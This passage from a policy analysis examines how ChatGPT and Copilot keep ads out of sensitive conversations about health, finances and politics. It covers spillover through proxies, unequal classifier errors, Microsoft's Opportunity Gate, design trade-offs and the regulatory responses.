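4. Illness and political belief also affect what people say in conversations about other subjects.
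5. An excluded topic can therefore still shape the ads in neighbouring conversations.

Special Ad Audiences are the best evidence for the first two steps, because the bias remained after Facebook removed age and gender from the calculation. The experiments by Ali and by Imana support the third step, but they do not prove that proxies caused the skew, because outsiders could not see whether Facebook's system used a person's sex directly. The Justice Department alleged that the system relied partly on protected characteristics. LinkedIn's results also suggest that the third step is only a tendency.

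The fourth step seems safe. The woman who told ChatGPT about her numb hand may ask a week later for dictation software, a jar opener and shoes without laces. None of these requests mentions an illness, so ads could appear beneath all of them.

The fifth step is harder to establish, because a placement rule works differently from Facebook's bans. Facebook removed targeting options but kept showing the ads. If OpenAI's classifier recognises the conversation about the numb hand, no ad appears there, and no proxy can get around that. The system also cannot learn which ads people click in such conversations. The Facebook cases are therefore a poor guide to conversations on excluded topics, except those the classifier misses.

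Outside the zone, the analogy holds much better. Suppose people who ask about dictation software click on a health insurer's ads more than most people do. OpenAI's system could learn this from the clicks and start showing the insurer's ads beside such questions, even if it had no information about anyone's numb hand and OpenAI had deleted every sensitive conversation. Unlike an ad for dictation software, which answers what she asked, the insurance ad would depend on something she had not said in that chat.

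The same could happen with politics. A user who asks for a newspaper, a flagpole or a bicycle lane map may reveal a little about how they vote, and several such chats reveal more. OpenAI refuses political ads, so no campaign could exploit this directly, but a company selling subscriptions or T-shirts might.

Nobody has shown that ChatGPT's ads work this way, but the Facebook cases make it likely enough that an operator should not say a placement rule keeps health or politics out of advertising altogether. The rule only keeps ads out of the conversations it covers.

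### Housing, jobs and credit on ChatGPT

OpenAI avoids part of Facebook's problem by banning ads for individual jobs and for individual homes to rent or buy. A landlord cannot advertise a flat on ChatGPT, so the system does not select which users see such an ad. Websites that carry these listings may advertise if neither the ad nor the page it links to mentions a specific job or home.

This exception matters because ad delivery can be skewed even when an ad doesn't offer a specific job. Ali and colleagues' ads for taxi drivers and lumberjacks described a kind of work and linked to a job site. A similar ad might meet OpenAI's rule if the linked page showed no particular job. If the system showed ads for nursing work mostly to women and ads for engineering mostly to men, it would repeat Facebook's pattern.

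Credit ads are less restricted. OpenAI may approve American advertisers of credit cards, mortgages, car loans and personal loans case by case. Its approval process checks the business and the ad, but the delivery system can still show a licensed, honest lender's offers mainly to one group. Education is also a gap, since OpenAI lists it among the main categories for its early advertising. The college experiments found skewed delivery of education ads without any unusual targeting.

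People can lose out by seeing too few loan ads or too many. They may miss a chance to buy a home if they never see a good mortgage offer, or borrow at a bad rate if they see many offers of personal loans. The finding that accounts from poorer neighbourhoods saw more ads on ChatGPT is compatible with either harm, because the published figures do not separate mortgages from personal loans.

The placement rule helps only some borrowers. It covers serious financial hardship, so no lender's ad should appear when a man writes that he cannot pay his rent. But he may instead ask how to sell his bicycle by Friday, or which meals cost under a dollar. These ordinary questions are also evidence about his finances, and a system that predicts who will click on a loan ad could learn to use them.

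OpenAI might also find it harder than a traditional publisher to blame the advertiser. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects American platforms from liability for content that other people provide. Ali and colleagues suggested in 2019 that Facebook's part in choosing an ad's audience might weaken its claim to be a neutral publisher. OpenAI's system also chooses the audience, and it writes an introduction to the ad. How courts would treat this is uncertain.

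### When the exclusion itself is unequal

An exclusion zone can also treat groups differently even if none of its rules mention a group, most simply when its classifier misses more of one group's sensitive conversations than another's. Suppose a placement classifier catches 95% of sensitive conversations in mainstream English but 85% of those in a dialect it handles badly. It would then be three times as likely to treat a sensitive conversation in that dialect as fit for ads. If the dialect accounted for a tenth of all sensitive conversations, overall recall would still be 94%, and the operator might not notice the problem.

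Blocking too many ads can also treat people unequally. OpenAI keeps ads out of conversations about contentious identity issues. A classifier that has learned to associate same-sex marriage with controversy might block ads when two women ask for help planning their wedding but allow them when a man and a woman do, though neither couple is discussing a contentious issue. The women would lose little by missing an ad for a venue, but the system would be treating their marriage as controversial.

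The advertiser rules may add to this. OpenAI does not permit ads that "meaningfully" refer to sensitive social issues such as race, religion, immigration or gender identity. A strict reading could exclude a scholarship for Black students or a travel agency for pilgrims. OpenAI evidently does not apply the rule to every mention, because it allows licensed American lawyers to advertise immigration services. Still, businesses that serve a minority have more reason than others to worry about how a reviewer will read their ads.

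Disability creates a more direct conflict between keeping ads out of health conversations and preventing discrimination. The Fair Housing Act protects disabled people, and the harm in the Facebook cases was often that people didn't see an ad. A placement rule withholds ads from people who disclose a serious health condition. A man with multiple sclerosis who asks for advice on finding a ground-floor flat might see no ad for a housing website, while a healthy man who asks the same question does. The rule protects the first man's privacy and peace of mind by showing him fewer ads.

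Meta's way of measuring variance would not reveal this. Its eligible ratio is based on the ads each group saw from all advertisers. Suppose users with serious illnesses make up 10% of the people an advertiser wants to reach, but see half as many ads as everyone else because so many of their chats are closed to ads. They would account for about 5% of ad views. If they also accounted for 5% of the views of a particular ad, its variance would be almost zero, even though it had reached them half as often as other users.

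The loss is probably smaller in an assistant than on Facebook. A Facebook user can't ask for a job ad they aren't shown, and may never learn that it exists. The man looking for a flat can ask ChatGPT which websites list accessible homes and get an answer without any advertising. It would be a more serious problem for him if the assistant recommended fewer good websites once he mentioned his illness than if he missed an ad.

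Levelling down also has a different effect here. Everyone loses opportunities if Meta shows a job ad to fewer people in every group. If OpenAI lowers its threshold for blocking ads until it catches distress equally well in every dialect, everyone sees fewer ads, and people in distress get the protection they were promised. Equal treatment is therefore a reason to block more ads in sensitive conversations, but also to take care not to block them in ordinary conversations merely because of who is speaking.

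## Ways to enforce the line, and the case for having no ads

An operator whose classifier misses too many sensitive conversations can lower the threshold. It can also change what the classifier looks for, how much it reads and how long its decisions last, or ask users and human reviewers to catch what it misses.

| Design | Errors it reduces | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Block listed topics | Misses in subjects on the list | Ads appear by default wherever the list or the classifier falls short |
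| Admit only people who want to buy | Misses in chats that have nothing to do with shopping | Most of the ad space |
| Judge the whole conversation | Misses after an early disclosure | Computing time and more wrongful blocks |
| Pause ads after a disclosure | Misses in later chats | Wrongful blocks that last for days |
| Let users mark a chat | Both kinds, for people who use the option | Foresight on the user's part |
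| Have people review samples | Future errors of both kinds | Strangers read private chats |

### Blocking topics or admitting shoppers

OpenAI's placement rule lists what to exclude, so ads can still appear in a sensitive conversation that the classifier misses. The opposite rule would allow ads only where the user clearly wants to buy something. A rambling account of a bad week would then carry no ads, even if the classifier didn't flag it as sensitive.

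In the earlier example of 100 million conversations a day, a topic classifier with 95% recall misses 250,000 of the 5 million sensitive ones. Suppose that 7% of conversations show an intention to buy, close to the share Southern reported, and that the share is the same among sensitive conversations. A rule that checked only for an intention to buy would allow ads in 350,000 sensitive conversations, more than the topic classifier alone. Requiring conversations to pass both checks would reduce that to 17,500.

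That figure is probably too low, because distress is easiest to overlook when someone is shopping. But even if the classifier missed 15% of sensitive shopping conversations, the total would be 52,500, about a fifth of the original number. The conversations open to ads would fall from about 93 million to 6.5 million, but the operator would lose a smaller share of its revenue because advertisers mostly want shoppers.

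### Microsoft's Opportunity Gate

Microsoft combines the two rules in Copilot, as Zuo, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe in *AdsWorldEngine*. At each turn, a component called the Opportunity Gate decides whether to show ads before another model searches for them. Fixed rules enforce policy and privacy requirements, and a trained model estimates whether an ad would help. The gate allows ads when the user is planning a purchase or the assistant's reply names concrete options. It is meant to block them when the conversation is sensitive or purely informational, or when an ad would disrupt it.

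To train the model, annotators labelled 30,000 conversations according to written guidelines. GPT-5 wrote an explanation for each label, and a check removed explanations that contradicted the label or the guidelines, which left 27,000 examples. The team first trained an open model, Qwen3, to imitate 24,000 of them, then used the other 3,000 for reinforcement learning. In that stage, the model earned 1 point for a correct decision, lost 1 for withholding a suitable ad and lost 2 for allowing an unsuitable one.

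Zuo and colleagues compare the result with GPT-5 working from a written prompt, and report only relative changes. But they give the changes for both error rates and for balanced accuracy, which is enough to recover the rates themselves. Let T be the share of suitable conversations in which GPT-5 allows ads, and F the share of unsuitable ones. Balanced accuracy is (T + 1 − F) ÷ 2, and the reported changes give two equations:

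0.3907F = 0.0251 × (T + 1 − F)

0.1719T − 0.7542F = 0.0409 × (T + 1 − F)

The solution is a T of about 95% and an F of about 12%.

| Model | Change in unsuitable ads allowed | Change in suitable ads allowed | Implied rates (unsuitable, suitable) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with a prompt | – | – | 12%, 95% |
| Qwen3 after imitation | −75% | −17% | 3%, 79% |
| Qwen3 after reinforcement learning | −39% | 0% | 7%, 95% |

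The finished gate therefore still allows ads in about 7% of the conversations where annotators wanted none. Many of those were harmless requests for information, so the 7% figure doesn't measure how often the gate allows ads in conversations about illness or distress. The model that only imitated the labels let through less than half as many unwanted ads, but Microsoft considered it too cautious.

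Under Microsoft's point system, an ad with probability p of being unsuitable earns 1 − 3p points on average if shown and 2p − 1 if withheld, so withholding it is better only when p is above 40%. An operator that considered showing an unsuitable ad 50 times as bad as withholding a suitable one would withhold the ad once p passed about 2%. Microsoft's weighting may be reasonable for an ad that merely distracts, but it is far too lenient for an ad beside a diagnosis, unless the fixed rules have already caught the conversation.

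Zuo and colleagues also found that words about products could bias models toward showing ads in conversations with no commercial aim. One user asked which shade of concealer would suit her, and the assistant explained how to judge her skin's undertone. The annotators wanted no ad because she was asking for information the assistant could give. GPT-5 would have allowed one on the grounds that she would probably need to buy concealer, and the model trained only by imitation made the same mistake. Reinforcement learning corrected the mistake in this case.

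The same bias could do more harm in conversations about health. Someone who asks whether ibuprofen is safe with blood pressure tablets mentions two products but may not want to buy either.

Cleaning the training data may have removed some useful examples of this kind. In one discarded case, a user was looking for a camping resort for a family with teenagers. The annotator said no ads should be shown, and GPT-5 generated an argument that the annotator was wrong. Many people would agree with GPT-5, but cases where people and models disagree are the most useful for training a gate on a disputed boundary.

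Microsoft tested the whole system in Copilot for 20 days. Ad coverage rose by 74% and revenue per mille, a standard measure of ad income, rose by 22%. A system can therefore include a gate trained to avoid unwanted ads and still show many more ads overall. Zuo and colleagues give no separate figures for sensitive conversations, but if the gate missed as many of them as before, the extra coverage would probably put more ads in them.

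### How much to read, and for how long

Companies already have a commercial reason to read more than the last message. According to Qiu and Mei (2026), *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, Microsoft says that the whole conversation in a session triggers Copilot's ads. A request for "cheaper ones" can't be understood without the messages before it. Neither can "and what would that cost?" when the user has just described her biopsy, and a gate that checked only the last message would probably allow an ad there.

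Checking the whole conversation takes longer, and a single early remark can block ads for the rest of a long chat. It also gives the model that chooses the ads more private material to work with. An operator could avoid the privacy problem by giving the whole conversation only to the gate that decides whether ads are allowed, and sending the ad system just the latest request.

Even a gate that checks the whole chat starts over in the next one. A man who writes on Monday that he cannot pay his rent can see ads on Tuesday when he asks for cheap dinner ideas. A pause would keep ads out of all his chats for, say, ten days after a disclosure.

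A pause also blocks ads in later conversations that the classifier misses. Without a pause, the woman who asks about her cancer once a week has a 41% chance of seeing an ad beside one of those conversations within a year. If each conversation the classifier catches started a new ten-day pause, then after the first week she could see an ad only if the classifier missed two of her weekly conversations in a row. Her chance over the year would fall to between 3% and 4%, assuming the errors are independent.

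But wrongful blocks would last ten days too. If someone has three ordinary conversations a day and the classifier wrongly blocks 2% of them, about 45% of those conversations would lose their ads because of a wrongful block in the previous ten days. The operator could limit this by requiring a higher classifier score to start a pause than to block ads in a single chat. It would also have to keep a record of the pause, which may count as health data in Europe. Storing only the date when ads resume would reveal less than storing the reason.

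### Marks by users and checks by people

Users can identify their painful chats better than any classifier can. ChatGPT users can already avoid ads by using Temporary Chats, but the assistant's memory doesn't work in those chats. A switch that removed ads from an ordinary chat would work without inferring anything about the user's health. It would do little for people who start by asking about mattresses and unexpectedly end up talking about their marriage.

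The operator could therefore offer the switch again where an ad appears. Snyder shows that in May the menu on a ChatGPT ad let users hide the ad, learn more about it, ask ChatGPT about it or report it. A fifth option, "no ads in this chat", would come too late for the first ad but would prevent later ones. It would also alert the operator that it may have placed an ad in a sensitive conversation. People who simply dislike ads would use the option too. OpenAI already gives free users fewer messages if they opt out of ads.

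Human reviewers see conversations too late to stop an ad, but they can find errors that no user reports. In the earlier example, a random sample of 10,000 conversations cleared for ads contains about 27 misses, enough for reviewers to notice if the rate doubled. Suicide is a much rarer topic, and the same sample would probably contain one miss or none, so a stronger model would have to select likely cases first, as Stamatis and colleagues did with Ash. Either way, someone reads what users believed they were telling only a machine, so the operator should ask for consent or remove identifying details.

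### How OpenAI handles mistakes

OpenAI says automated systems do most of its ad reviews, and that people take over some decisions depending on severity, confidence and risk. After approving an ad, it monitors user feedback, automated metrics and continuing quality evaluations. Users can report an ad in ChatGPT. When OpenAI confirms a problem, it may limit, pause or remove the ad, and it reviews the incident afterwards to improve its rules and detection.

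Most of these remedies deal with bad ads and bad advertisers. If an honest mattress ad appears beneath a message about cancer, the fault is in the placement classifier, so pausing that ad does not stop another from appearing beneath the next such message. The reporting tool has the same weakness because it is for ads that seem "unsafe, misleading, or otherwise problematic", and a user may see nothing wrong with the mattress ad itself.

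OpenAI does not publish its miss rate, its threshold, or how many reports concern ads in sensitive conversations. In a March update to its launch announcement, it reported "no impact on consumer trust metrics" and low dismissal rates, but gave no figures. Misses would barely change such averages. In the earlier example, the assistant shows about 18.7 million ads a day, 50,000 of them in sensitive conversations. If users dismissed all 50,000, the overall dismissal rate would rise by less than 0.3 percentage points.

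### Markey's letter and the regulators

On 22 January, before the first ads appeared, Markey (2026) sent OpenAI nine questions with a deadline of 12 February. He asked how the company would keep ads out of conversations about health, mental health and politics, whether it would use information from those conversations for advertising, and whether it had tested its chatbot's recommendations for manipulation. He gave the example of a user in crisis who sees no ad at the time but later gets ads based on what they said, and called such spillover "not only possible but predictable".

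Markey also wrote to Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Snap and xAI. OpenAI spokesperson Liz Bourgeois told the press that advertising would help keep the technology "freely accessible to everyday people", according to a mirror copy of The Verge's report (2026). Neither OpenAI nor Markey appears to have published a written reply.

OpenAI partly answered the question about placement in a later policy that describes its three tests. The question about spillover is still open. Three days before the deadline, OpenAI announced that it would match ads to the current topic, past chats and earlier interactions with ads, and the announcement made no exception for sensitive chats.

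In June a coalition of state attorneys general was investigating OpenAI, and New York subpoenaed records on advertising, user data and the protection of minors (HNGN, *A coalition of state attorneys general is investigating OpenAI over ChatGPT*, 2026). OpenAI said it was cooperating. The same month, members of Congress proposed a ban on selling health and location data that people enter into AI systems (Ofonagoro, *US Lawmakers Seek Ban on Selling AI Chatbot Health Data*, 2026). A ban on sales would change little in ChatGPT, because OpenAI chooses the ads itself and says it never sells users' data to advertisers.

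The European Commission went further on 31 August, when it designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the DSA. OpenAI must comply by the end of December, and its duties include ad transparency, as Rijo (2026) reports in *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users*. It must also assess and reduce risks, undergo independent audits and provide access to data, according to Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*.

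Access to data could help most, since researchers might finally be able to measure how often sensitive conversations are missed. But Vermeulen and Lemoine write that the duties apply to ChatGPT's search function, and people often confide in the assistant without searching. ChatGPT is also designated as a search engine, not an online platform, so the designation does not settle whether the DSA's ban on ads based on sensitive profiling applies. No regulator appears to have ruled on an ad in a sensitive ChatGPT conversation.

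### Access and incentives

OpenAI defends ads as a way to pay for wide access. Its *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) argues that who gets access to powerful AI will affect whether it spreads opportunity or deepens existing divides. It adds that ads let people use ChatGPT more without paying and help small businesses reach customers who would otherwise never have heard of them. Altman made the same argument in February when he answered Anthropic's Super Bowl commercials, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026).

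This is a good argument for having some ads, because many people cannot afford a subscription, but a weak one for showing them in sensitive conversations. If those make up 5% of the total and would earn as much per conversation as the rest, excluding them costs about $50 million for every $1 billion of revenue. The people who gain access through ads also see the ads that are mistakenly shown in sensitive conversations, and Lurie and colleagues found that accounts from poorer neighbourhoods saw more ads.

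Anthropic's case for no ads is mainly about incentives. Its *Claude is a space to think* gives the example of a user who mentions trouble sleeping. An assistant without ads would explore causes such as stress or habits, while one that depends on ads also has a reason to look for something to sell. OpenAI says its ads never influence ChatGPT's replies. Anthropic argues that even ads kept separate from the replies reward a company for keeping people in the chat, although the most useful conversation may be a short one. OpenAI says it does not optimise for time spent.

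Because Anthropic earns its money from businesses and subscribers, it can afford to go without ads more easily than OpenAI can. It admits that the choice has trade-offs and that other companies might reasonably decide differently, and it promises to explain why if it changes course.

Zoë Hitzig, the researcher who resigned from OpenAI when the ads began, does not think ads are inherently wrong. In her essay, reprinted by DT Next as *OpenAI is making the mistakes Facebook made. I quit*, she expected the first ads to follow OpenAI's principles. She worried that later versions might not, because the company was building "an economic engine that creates strong incentives to override its own rules". She cited Facebook as a precedent, which promised users control over their data and votes on its policies, and gradually abandoned both commitments.

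Hitzig proposes three ways to keep assistants affordable without leaving the rules to the company. Businesses that use AI to replace paid work could pay a surcharge that funds free access. A board of independent experts and users' representatives could have binding authority to decide which conversations the company may use for ads and what counts as a material policy change. Or a cooperative with a legal duty to users could control their data. Under the second proposal, OpenAI could not have opened medical advice to ads in April by editing its own page.

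Others want governments to step in. In the University of Sydney article, Raffaele Ciriello calls for a publicly funded assistant alongside the commercial ones, like the one Switzerland has begun to build, and for penalties for companies that break advertising rules. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights doubts that a language model can reliably tell which of billions of personal questions are sensitive, and suggests regular independent audits.

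### Useful offers for people who need care

A strict exclusion can also withhold useful information. Qiu and Mei point out that people with limited time and attention may benefit from being shown relevant products. The woman with the numb hand may have no insurance and not know that a nearby clinic offers cheap nerve tests. OpenAI may approve ads for hospitals, urgent care, medical tests and health insurance, but its placement rule hides them from the people most likely to need them.

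However, ChatGPT can name the clinic in its answer without anyone paying for the mention. An auction would favour the clinic with the best combination of bid and relevance, which may not be the cheapest or the best for her. A government-run clinic could not advertise, since OpenAI refuses government ads. The objection is stronger where the assistant has little information about local services or current prices.

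The operator could meet much of the objection to ads in health conversations by letting users ask for offers. Anthropic concedes that ads which users explicitly choose to see might avoid some of its concerns. A request would show that a user wants offers, which her symptoms alone do not. Each request should cover only one occasion, since a frightened person might agree to almost anything that promises help.

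### The record since March

OpenAI's policy changes partly confirm Hitzig's warning. In April, less than three months after launching ads with a promise to keep them away from health, the company allowed them alongside general medical advice. But it also explicitly barred ads from personal health conversations and, later, from conversations about hardships such as grief.

The April change plainly permits something OpenAI had blocked before, so the protection for health as a subject has shrunk. The additions may only describe what the classifier was already doing. For people who disclose an illness, the written protection is more explicit than it was in March, though the limits OpenAI spelled out in November may have narrowed it. These trends don't show simple erosion, and eight months is short compared with the years over which Facebook's promises weakened.

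The rule's effect also depends on the classifier's threshold. OpenAI could raise the threshold to let more ads into sensitive conversations, or lower it to let in fewer, without changing the policy's wording or adding an entry to the changelog.
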